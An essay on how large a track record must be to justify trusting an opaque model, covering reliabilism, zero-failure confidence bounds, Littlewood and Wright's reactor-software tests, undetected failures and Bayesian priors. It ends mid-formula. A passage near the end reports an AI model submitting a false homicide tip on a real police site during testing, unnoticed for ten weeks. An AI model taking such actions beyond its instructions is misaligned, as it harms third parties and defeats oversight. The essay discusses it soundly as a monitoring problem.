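# How large and varied a track record must be to justify trusting a model

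## What a track record is asked to prove

A track record is the set of past cases in which someone checked a model's output and counted the successes and failures. A model here is any system that turns an input into a prediction, a classification or an answer, such as a weather forecasting program, a program that looks for tumours in scans, or a chatbot. Track records matter most when nobody can follow the model's workings, in which case philosophers call the model opaque. A modern machine-learning model computes its output using a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted to fit past examples. An engineer can read all of these numbers and still not know why the model classified one scan as healthy and another as unhealthy.

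People who rely on opaque models usually defend doing so by arguing that a model that has been right before will probably be right again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe this as the standard approach in machine learning. Developers measure a model's errors on a set of test cases and use the result to estimate its errors in use. Huang and Grote write that the estimate is good under certain conditions, such as a large enough test set and a match between the test cases and those the model will meet in practice. On this approach, the argument for the model is purely inductive (it reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones), and opacity makes no difference to it. How large the test set must be and how close the match must be are questions for statistics, safety engineering and the philosophy of science.

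### Being reliable and having evidence of it

The philosophical theory behind this kind of trust is process reliabilism. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Memory and a good look at something nearby meet this standard, but guesswork and wishful thinking don't. The believer doesn't have to explain the process or know that it is reliable. For example, someone who has forgotten her evidence for a fact can still be justified in believing it. The process doesn't have to be perfect either. Goldman gave no figure for how reliable it must be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold only somewhere well above one half. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms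 under the name computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if no one can show how.

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to reliabilism. He imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day this power leads Norman to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour concluded that Norman's belief is not justified, even though a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists have several replies, but even if they are right, a hospital deciding whether to buy a scan-reading program needs some reason to think the program is reliable.

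Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, distinguishes reliability from a track record. He treats reliability as a disposition, which concerns what would happen over a suitable range of cases. A thermometer that has just left the assembly line may be perfectly reliable although nobody has tested it, just as a rubber band can be elastic although nobody ever stretches it. A track record is usually the most direct evidence of reliability available, but a good model may not have one yet, and a poor model may have built one by luck. The question of how much past success is enough is therefore about the evidence for reliability rather than reliability itself.

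Engineers use "reliability" in a broader sense, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. A simple count of successes and failures is evidence only about reliability in the narrower sense, the chance that a model is right over a stated range of cases and conditions.

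### From checked cases to the next output

Someone who trusts a model because of its track record makes three inferences. They estimate a failure rate from checked cases, infer the range of cases over which that rate holds, and then draw a conclusion about the next output. Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest scans, and radiologists check its answers on 1,000 scans and find 990 of them right. Each checked scan is a trial. In other settings, a trial might be a test question, a patient, a demand on a safety system or a mile of driving.

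The failure rate is the long-run share of trials in which the program fails (or, for something like a car, the number of failures per mile). The hospital wants to know this rate, but nobody observes it. The radiologists observed the share of failures in their sample, which was 1%. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) distinguishes the two quantities as empirical error, the average error on the sample, and risk, the expected error over everything the model might meet.

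An upper confidence bound uses test results to put a ceiling on the true failure rate. For 10 failures in 1,000 scans, the 95% bound is about 1.7%. (With no failures, the bound is about three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three.) The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If many hospitals ran tests of this kind and calculated their bounds in the same way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. This is often misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1.7%. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that guarantees of this sort hold before anyone draws the sample. A particular set of 1,000 scans may be unrepresentative by bad luck.

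Estimating the chance that the failure rate is low requires a prior, which is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible failure rates before seeing the record. The posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. Two people with different priors can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same record. Durán discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is chance. Durán denies that this score justifies believing someone is a criminal on the basis of their face, because the scientific grounds are missing. Priors can support a similar argument. A person who thought it close to impossible for faces to reveal crime would first suspect that something about the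 photographs explained the score.

A failure rate also depends on the range of cases it covers. A program that fails on 1% of chest scans has, other things being equal, a 1% chance of failing on the next one. But the next scan may also be of a child and from an ageing machine, and the program's failure rate may be different for each of these groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Richard Feldman, whose version Alston sets out, saw two ways to choose the group badly. A group with only one member can only have a failure rate of 0 or 100%, while a very broad group gives the same rate to cases that plainly differ. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues against counting every possible input, because an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range and unreliable over the whole. For someone deciding whether to use the program,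 the natural range is the mix of inputs and circumstances it will meet in use, which engineers call the operational profile.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep-learning models (the large, many-layered kind behind most current AI), but thinks that past success alone cannot justify trusting them. Training can yield many models that perform equally well on the test and then behave very differently in use. In many fields, extreme cases are also common enough, taken together, that even a test set with plenty of them will have missed others. Opacity makes both problems worse, since nobody can inspect the model to find out where it will fail. Duede makes an exception where users can check the outputs independently.

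Duede seems to disagree with Huang and Grote less than it first appears. Huang and Grote say that test results are a good guide under certain conditions, and Duede says that users of opaque models can rarely know whether such conditions hold. If that's right, they disagree mostly about the conditions.

### Four assumptions

The 1.7% ceiling depends on four assumptions: that the trials resemble the conditions of use, that they are independent, that the test did not shape the model, and that somebody notices the failures. Any of these can be false without changing the count of 990 out of 1,000.

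A low failure rate on mostly easy cases doesn't show that a model can handle hard ones. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 scans contained a tumour, and that all ten failures were missed tumours. The program was then right about every healthy patient but wrong about half of the sick ones. Its failure rate would stay near 1% in general screening, where 2% of patients are also affected, but would be about 25% in a cancer clinic where half the patients have tumours. A program that answered "healthy" every time would have been right about 980 of these scans. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, makes the general point that when 2% of patients have a disease, any model that rarely reports it will nearly always be right, even if its outputs have little to do with the disease.

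The flaw in Vandenburgh's main example is harder to spot. Developers trained a model to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays, taking the negative images from one public collection and the positive ones from another. The model did extremely well in testing, partly because it had learned differences between the two collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It did less well on images from elsewhere. Conditions can also change after the test. Grote and colleagues mention that the virus mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value.

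There is a fair amount of evidence that this assumption fails in practice. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often failed to be reliably useful. Such cases can show that this gap between scores and usefulness exists in several fields, but not how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. How far a record from one hospital applies to another depends on the between-setting variation, which is how much the model's true performance differs from one setting to another.

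Even when every trial is typical of use, the trials may not be independent, and related trials can add little evidence beyond the first. Suppose the 1,000 scans came from 100 patients, ten scans each, and the ten failures were all on one patient with unusual anatomy. If a patient's ten scans all succeed or all fail together, the hospital has only 100 independent trials, with one failure. The observed failure rate is still 1%, but the 95% ceiling rises from 1.7% to about 4.7%. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical theory that Sterkenburg analyses, avoids this problem by assuming that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

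A pupil who practises on the actual exam paper breaks the third assumption. Machine-learning developers try to respect it by splitting their data into a training set, for building the model, and a test or holdout set, for measuring it. Grote and colleagues call using the same data for both "double dipping", and conclude that a developer can use the test set only once if the simple guarantee is to hold. But developers are tempted to use it to choose between versions. Say a company builds 100 versions of the scan program, each with a true failure rate of 2%, tries them all on the 1,000 scans and sells the one with the best score. Each version has about a 1% chance of getting 990 or more right by luck. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 64%. A hospital that buys a winner with 990 right, without knowing about the other 99 versions, will calculate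 a ceiling of 1.7% for a program whose true failure rate is 2%.

The last assumption is that any failure is recorded as a failure. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such occasions she concludes that the gauge is accurate. But she has learned the state of the tank only from the gauge. One diagnosis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge, so the gauge's clean record is no evidence that it is accurate.

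Real tests are seldom that bad, but milder versions are common. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found wrong answer keys so widespread in popular benchmarks that they hid real failures by the models. After the researchers cleaned up examples from fifteen of these benchmarks, the leading models of the time still failed on simple tasks, including primary-school word problems. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are often graded by software that decides whether a run has passed. Software engineers call this software a test oracle, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) identifies it as the part of a test suite whose failures are hardest to notice.

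In the hospital, the radiologists are the oracle. Suppose they and the program both tend to miss one kind of faint tumour, and 30 of the 990 "right" answers were scans in which both missed it. The program was then right 960 times, and its observed failure share is 4%, not 1%. Checking more scans in the same way would not correct this. After 100,000 scans, the calculated ceiling would be just above 1%, and the hospital would be more confident in the wrong figure.

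## How many trials without failure bound a failure rate

Suppose the program that looks for tumours has a true failure rate of p and the scans are independent trials. The chance that it gets one scan right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n right in a row is (1 − p)^n. A program that fails on 1% of scans therefore has a 37% chance of getting through 100 scans without a failure, and a 5% chance of getting through 299.

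Testers find the zero-failure bound by running this calculation backwards. After n trials without a failure, they look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. That rate is the 95% ceiling, because any higher rate would have made the clean run even less likely. If c is the confidence level (0.95 for a 95% bound), the equation is (1 − p)^n = 1 − c, and its solution is

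p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

The rule of three comes from the same equation. Taking natural logarithms at 95% confidence gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the ceiling on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 90% it becomes 2.3. The rule slightly overestimates the ceiling, giving 10.3% for 29 trials where the full formula gives 9.8%.

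| Independent trials, no failures | Confidence | Ceiling on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 95% | 10% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 4,603 | 99% | 0.1% |

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials without a failure. Bounding the rate at one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million trials. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more.

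The figure of 4,603 comes from a plan to test nuclear reactor software, described in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997). The software had to shut the reactor down safely in an emergency, and engineers call each such emergency a demand. The reactor's operator wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. It planned to run 5,000 realistic simulated demands with no failures, though 4,603 would have been enough. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest for a reactor, but this one had several other defences, including a simpler shutdown system with no software in it.

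Medical researchers often have far fewer trials. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended that doctors use the 3/n ceiling to interpret "zero numerators", results in which no patient had a particular complication. If none of 20 patients dies after an operation, the death rate could still be as high as 14%. If none of 1,500 patients has a serious reaction to a drug, the ceiling is still 1 in 500. A drug that seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 22% chance of seriously harming none of those 1,500.

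### What the ceiling leaves open

After 299 clean scans, the failure rate that best fits the program's record is zero, even though the ceiling is 1%. A 50% bound calculated the same way as the ceiling is about 0.23%. As an estimate of the failure rate, the ceiling will usually be too pessimistic and zero will usually be too optimistic.

The 95% is also not the chance that a program meets the 1% limit once it has passed the test. If hospitals test 100 programs that each have a true failure rate of 1.1%, using a separate set of 299 scans for each, about four will pass without a failure. The test will give each of those four a ceiling of just under 1%, which will be wrong.

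Littlewood and Wright also object that an upper bound on the failure rate gives no information about how high the rate might be if it exceeds the bound. Someone who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 still has 1% of doubt, and in that case the true rate could be 1 in 900 or 1 in 2. Littlewood and Wright suspect that in practice people treat the rate as if it were exactly 1 in 1,000, which they call dangerously misleading. A reactor's owner wants to know how likely the system is to get through, say, the next year's demands without failing, and the bound alone isn't enough to calculate that.

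The ceiling also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that scores 94% when nine in ten test pictures show cats and 86% when nine in ten show dogs. The reactor company avoided this problem by drawing its simulated demands at the frequencies it expected in real operation.

### Allowing some failures

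Zero-failure tests protect buyers well, but they often reject good models. Suppose the hospital runs 3/p₀ trials, where p₀ is the highest failure rate it will accept. A program that fails at exactly p₀ passes 5% of the time, as intended. A program with half that failure rate would average 1.5 failures during the test, so it passes only 22% of the time. Even a program with a tenth of that rate is rejected about one time in four. To have a 90% chance of passing, a program needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than p₀.

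A perfect score is also an odd requirement for a machine-learning model. Wiesbrock argues that such models will always get some inputs wrong, so a single failure doesn't show that a model is defective, and a buyer might be happy with one error in 10,000 cases. A hospital that accepts some errors needs an upper bound on the failure rate that it can calculate even when some trials fail.

When failures are rare and trials are many, the number of failures in a test roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures. The 95% ceiling on that expected number is the value that would give a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than the tester saw. It is about 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 17.0 for ten. Dividing it by the number of trials, or by hours or miles for something that runs continuously, gives the ceiling on the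 failure rate. Ten failures in 1,000 scans therefore give a ceiling of 1.7%.

The table below shows what it takes to demonstrate a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and how a good program would do.

| Failures allowed | Ceiling on expected failures | Trials needed | Chance that a program failing on 0.5% of scans passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 628 | 39% |
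| 3 | 7.8 | 773 | 46% |

If the hospital allows ten failures, the good program's chance of passing rises to 77%, but the test takes about 1,700 scans. A program that fails at exactly 1% still has only a 5% chance of passing each of these tests.

This holds only if the hospital chooses the test in advance. Suppose it plans to run 299 scans, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473 and apply the one-failure test instead. A program with a failure rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension raises it a bit more.

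### Continuing after a failure

The reactor engineers could not use a test that allowed some failures because, as Littlewood and Wright explain, nobody would license a safety system with a known fault, even if the test results still met the target. After any failure, the engineers would have to stop the test and find and remove the fault. The question was how many demands the repaired system should then have to handle without failure.

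One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and run the same test again. Its supporters thought this was cautious because it gives the system no credit for the demands it handled before the failure. Littlewood and Wright reply that it also ignores the failure. An early failure is evidence against the quality of the whole system, and perhaps against the people who built it. And if engineers can repeat the test as often as they like, any system will pass eventually, even if they never fix anything. A system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each time, so after about 70 attempts it has probably passed at least once.

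Littlewood and Wright propose counting every demand since testing began, including those that failed. Their Bayesian calculation starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. To be 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need 4,602 demands in total if there are no failures, 6,635 if there is one, 8,402 if there are two and 10,041 if there are three. (The ordinary confidence bound requires one more demand in each case.) If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must handle another 5,635 without failing, more than the 4,602 in the original test. If the first failure comes on the last demand of the original test, the repaired system must handle only 2,033 more without failing.

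Littlewood and Wright are dissatisfied with this rule because a system that fails late in the first test gets an easier second one. They prefer a target set directly on future use, such as an 82% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 demands. They chose 82% so that a system with no failures would again need 4,602 demands. The total rises to 9,681 with one failure and 14,766 with two. Even if the first failure comes on the 4,602nd demand, the system needs 5,079 more demands without a failure. They prove that a failure always makes the next test longer under this kind of rule, provided that the target covers more than one future demand.

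After n demands with no failures, the chance of getting through the next m without a failure is roughly n/(n + m). After j failures, it is roughly (n/(n + m))^(j + 1). Each failure therefore lowers the chance, and to get back to 82% the engineers must increase n almost in proportion to j + 1.

The two rules require increasingly different numbers of demands as failures accumulate. A system with nine failures meets the ceiling after 18,778 demands, or about one failure in every 2,100. It meets the prediction target only after 50,372 demands, or about one failure in every 5,600. A longer record brings the ceiling closer to the observed rate, so a system can pass with an observed rate nearer to the limit. That seems reasonable if the owner cares mainly about the limit, but it is too lenient if the owner cares about getting through the next 1,000 demands.

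Neither rule assumes that the repair lowered the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright defend this as cautious, since nobody knows how much a fault contributed to that rate. But they admit that their rules are not cautious enough in another respect, because a repair can introduce a new and worse fault.

This problem is probably more serious for machine learning. Wiesbrock points out that engineers can't find and correct the line of code where a neural network went wrong. They can retrain the network, but that may change its behaviour on cases it used to get right. In *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, Srivastava (2026) asks testers to state which version of a system their evidence is about. On the strictest view, the count of successes goes back to zero with every update. Discarding the old failures too would repeat the mistake that Littlewood and Wright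 found in the original proposal.

### Tests with few trials

Many tests of language models have far fewer than 4,603 trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several well-known examples. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three. Good test items are expensive. Law students and lawyers labelled the 510 documents in a benchmark on understanding contracts, at an estimated cost of about $2 million.

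For tests of this size, the method of calculating the ceiling matters. Developers who report uncertainty mostly use the normal approximation, which treats the observed score as a draw from a bell curve. It estimates the curve's width as the square root of q(1 − q)/n, where q is the observed share of failures in n trials. With no failures, q and the width are both zero, so a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%.

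Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation on simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, from 3 questions to 100. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

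Two common alternatives are the exact method and the Wilson method. The exact method uses the probability of each possible number of failures, and when there are no failures it gives the zero-failure bound. The Wilson method still uses a bell curve but calculates the curve's width separately for each possible true rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. The 95% ceilings for a test of 100 trials are as follows.

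| Failures in 100 trials | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson method or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact method's intervals wider than necessary. This is good advice for someone who wants to know whether a model's accuracy is nearer 60% or 70%, but less good for someone who wants a ceiling on rare failures. After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% Wilson ceiling is 2.6%. A model that fails slightly more often than that will still pass all 100 trials about 7% of the time, so the ceiling is too low more often than the 5% it should allow. The paper's simulations could hardly have shown this, since only about one in a hundred of the simulated models failed on fewer than 1% of questions. For safety limits, the exact method seems worth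 using despite its wider intervals.

Standard software may give a higher upper bound because most programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For n trials without a failure, the upper end of the exact two-sided interval is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n.

### Failures that nobody notices

These ceilings assume that the checkers notice every failure. If they catch only a share s of failures, a program with failure rate p produces a recorded failure with probability ps on each trial. After n trials with no recorded failures, the ceiling on ps is about 3/n, so the ceiling on p is about 3/(ns). For example, 300 scans without a recorded failure give a ceiling of 1% if radiologists catch all of the program's mistakes, 2% if they catch half, and 10% if they catch a tenth.

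The same correction works when there are some failures. In the hospital where the program failed on 40 of 1,000 scans and the radiologists noticed only ten of the failures, the share noticed, s, was a quarter. Dividing the ceiling of 1.7% by a quarter gives 6.8%, which is well above the actual failure rate of 4%. But the hospital doesn't know s.

A failure can be missing from a model's track record for weeks because no one has noticed it. On July 18, 2026, the AI company Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes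 the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, ten weeks later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

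Anyone counting the model's failures in August would have recorded the July run as a success. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the test instructions forbade the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A checker who compared the run with those instructions might therefore have missed the failure.

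Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". That is, it wants to know that s is high before it collects more trials. We can't estimate s from one incident, because nobody knows how many other failures the logs contain. Delays in discovering failures can also lower s temporarily, so it makes sense to exclude runs so recent that a failure might not have come to light.

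Testers can estimate s by planting failures. The hospital could mix 20 scans with wrong answers in with the real ones and count how many the radiologists catch. If they catch all 20, the 95% lower bound on s is 86%, and the hospital's ceiling rises by about a sixth. If they catch ten, the lower bound is only 30%, and the ceiling more than triples. Because either bound could be wrong, combining them guarantees only 90% confidence in the result. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true s is lower than the test suggests.

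### When the answer key is wrong

Most benchmarks use a computer, rather than experts such as radiologists, to compare the model's answers with a stored answer key, and the key contains mistakes. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. When failures are rare, mistakes in the key set a fairly hard limit on how low a failure rate the benchmark can establish.

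Suppose 1% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, and a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. The zero-failure bound requires 2,995 questions. The key will be wrong on about 30 of them, so a model that answers every question correctly will appear to fail about 30 times, and the calculated upper bound on its failure rate will be about 1.4%. A model with no recorded failures would have to have given the same wrong answers as the key, which would suggest that it had seen the key in training.

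Subtracting the key's error rate from the model's score doesn't help much. For yes-or-no questions, if the key and the model make mistakes independently, a perfect model will appear to fail on 1% of questions and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% will appear to fail on about 1.1%. Even if the developer knew the key's error rate exactly, they would need about 30,000 questions to have a 50% chance of showing that a perfect model was below the limit. If the 1% estimate came from an expert finding ten mistakes in 1,000 answers, the key's true error rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, a much larger uncertainty than the 0.1% the developer is trying to measure.

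It is better to have experts recheck every question on which the model and the answer key disagree. Rechecking about 30 disagreements takes an afternoon and removes the false failures. It also keeps developers from dismissing the last 1% of failures as errors in the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues found when they cleaned up popular benchmarks that such dismissals can hide real failures.

Rechecking the disagreements doesn't catch questions where the model and the key are wrong in the same way. Such cases are very rare if the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, but a model that learned from the same textbooks and websites as the people who wrote the key may well share their mistakes. To detect shared mistakes, the experts would also have to recheck a random sample of the agreements, and the rule of three applies to that sample too. If they recheck 300 agreements and find no shared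 mistakes, the ceiling on their rate is 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, they would have to recheck about 3,000, which is the whole test.

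## What a clean record adds to prior belief

To calculate the chance that the program will fail on the next scan, rather than just a ceiling on its failure rate, the hospital has to average over all the possible failure rates, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The weights come from a prior, updated by the record. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the best-known version of this calculation using a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

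Let q be the chance that the program gets a scan right. If the hospital knew q, the chance of n right answers in a row would be q^n. With a uniform prior, the posterior is therefore proportional to q^n, and it has to be (n + 1)q^n for the total probability to equal 1. The chance that the next answer is right is the average of q under this posterior:

∫₀¹ q × (n + 1)q^n dq = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule of succession assumes a uniform prior. After 299 clean scans, it gives a 1 in 301 chance of failure on the next scan, about a third of the 1% ceiling from the rule of three. Littlewood and Wright used the same prior in their calculations for the reactor software.

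A uniform prior is a strong opinion, though it looks neutral. It gives a 50% chance that the program is wrong more often than right, and only a 1% chance that it fails on fewer than 1 scan in 100. Few people would think that of a program that a competent company had built and tested. Someone else could claim to be just as ignorant but spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If their range runs from one in a million to 100%, then after the same 299 clean scans they would put the chance of failure on the next scan at about 1 in 2,300.

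### Failure rates too low to test

The choice of prior matters more as the required failure rate falls. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a common target for equipment on airliners. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can conclude when a system with such a requirement has run for t₀ hours without failing.

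They assume that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate per hour, and they describe the observer's prior by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The expected failure rate is a/b before the test and (a + x)/(b + t₀) after x failures in t₀ hours. The prior therefore works as if the observer had already watched the system for b hours and seen a failures. If the test produces no failures, the chance that the system runs for another t hours without failing is

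((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini treat all failure rates as equally likely, which amounts to setting a to 1 and b to 0. The more obvious choice, making both almost zero, works if the test produces some failures, but after a clean test the posterior no longer adds up to a finite total and can't yield a prediction. With a at 1 and b at 0, the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), which has the same form as n/(n + m) for the reactor's demands. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

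Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system they have built. They ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand so that, after a clean 1,000-hour test, they would give the system an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples (a = 0.11, b = 837.2), the observer already gave it a 46% chance before the test, and in another, 49.9%. They conclude that anyone who believes after such a short test that a system will last a million hours must have believed it from the start.

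That is slightly too strong. With b = 1 and a just above 0.1, the clean test doubles the chance of lasting a million hours, from 25% to 50%. But this observer gave the system only an even chance of passing the test. In general, a clean test can multiply someone's confidence in a claim by at most 1/s, where s is the probability they gave beforehand to a clean result. For someone who was 92% sure that the system would pass, as in the first example, confidence can grow by a factor of at most 1.09. If a test is so short that even a mediocre system would probably pass it, very high confidence afterwards has to come mostly from the prior.

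A strong prior could come from the developer's history. Suppose a company has used the same methods on ten earlier products and all ten met their reliability targets. The rule of succession gives the next product a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic flight controls, and point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. An observer could start with more faith in the company's methods, but then one more success would hardly change their mind, and Littlewood and Strigini found little quantitative evidence to support such faith. The earlier products' success is also hard to confirm, because a target of one failure per billion hours was no easier to check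 for them.

### The same record with different priors

As a simpler example, suppose a model is either good, failing on 1 trial in 100,000, or bad, failing on 1 in 100, and it completes 300 trials without failing. A good model would do this 99.7% of the time and a bad one 4.9% of the time. The record therefore multiplies the prior odds that the model is good by about 20, whatever they were, so the final odds still depend on the prior.

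| Prior odds that the model is good | Chance that it is bad after 300 clean trials | Chance of failure on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.5% | 6 in 100,000 |
| 1 to 1 | 4.7% | 5 in 10,000 |
| 1 to 9 | 31% | 3 in 1,000 |

All three people have seen the same trials and reasoned correctly, but the first can reasonably trust the model with tasks that the third should not give it. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is bad. In this example, a person who starts with even odds would need about 219 more clean trials to become as confident as one who starts at 9 to 1 in the model's favor.

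After 1,000 clean trials, the first two people agree that the chance of failure is almost exactly 1 in 100,000. But the trials alone only support a ceiling of 0.3%. The figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from their assumption that the model is either very good or fairly bad. Someone who also thought it might fail on 1 trial in 2,000 would still be unsure of the rate.

### Using the worst prior that fits the evidence

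Real assessors have to consider a range of failure rates, and they are usually bad at assigning probabilities to them. Strigini and Povyakalo note in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But an expert on safety-critical software works on relatively few products and may never learn their true failure rates.

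In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor need only state a partial prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result after the test. Whatever the assessor's complete prior would have been, it could not have given a worse result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proved a theorem of this kind in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 2,000 (0.0005). Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.0005 and 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.0105, about 21 times the expert's limit, and nearly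 all of it comes from the 1% chance that the system always fails.

A single success rules out a system that always fails, so after some clean demands a different prior is the worst. Let y be the expert's limit, x the remaining doubt and n the number of clean demands. Bishop and colleagues show that the worst prior still has only two points, with probability 1 − x at y and x at some higher rate z. The chance of failure on the next demand is

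[y(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + (1 − z)^n x],

and z is whatever value makes this largest. If z is very high, the clean record nearly rules it out, and if z is close to y, it does little harm. After 50 clean demands, the worst value is about 1 in 50, and the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.000573. That is only 15% above the expert's limit. An expert who started with 90% confidence would need about 500 clean demands to get almost as low.

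The result never falls below 0.0005, however long the clean record is. The expert did not say how far below the limit the rate might be, so the worst-case prior puts that 99% exactly at the limit.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They took the rate of fatal events for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and asked how many miles without one would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. The assessor's partial prior is a confidence θ that the car has met its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. If p is the human rate and ε the goal, the worst prior puts the rest of the probability just above p, and the car needs about

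ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

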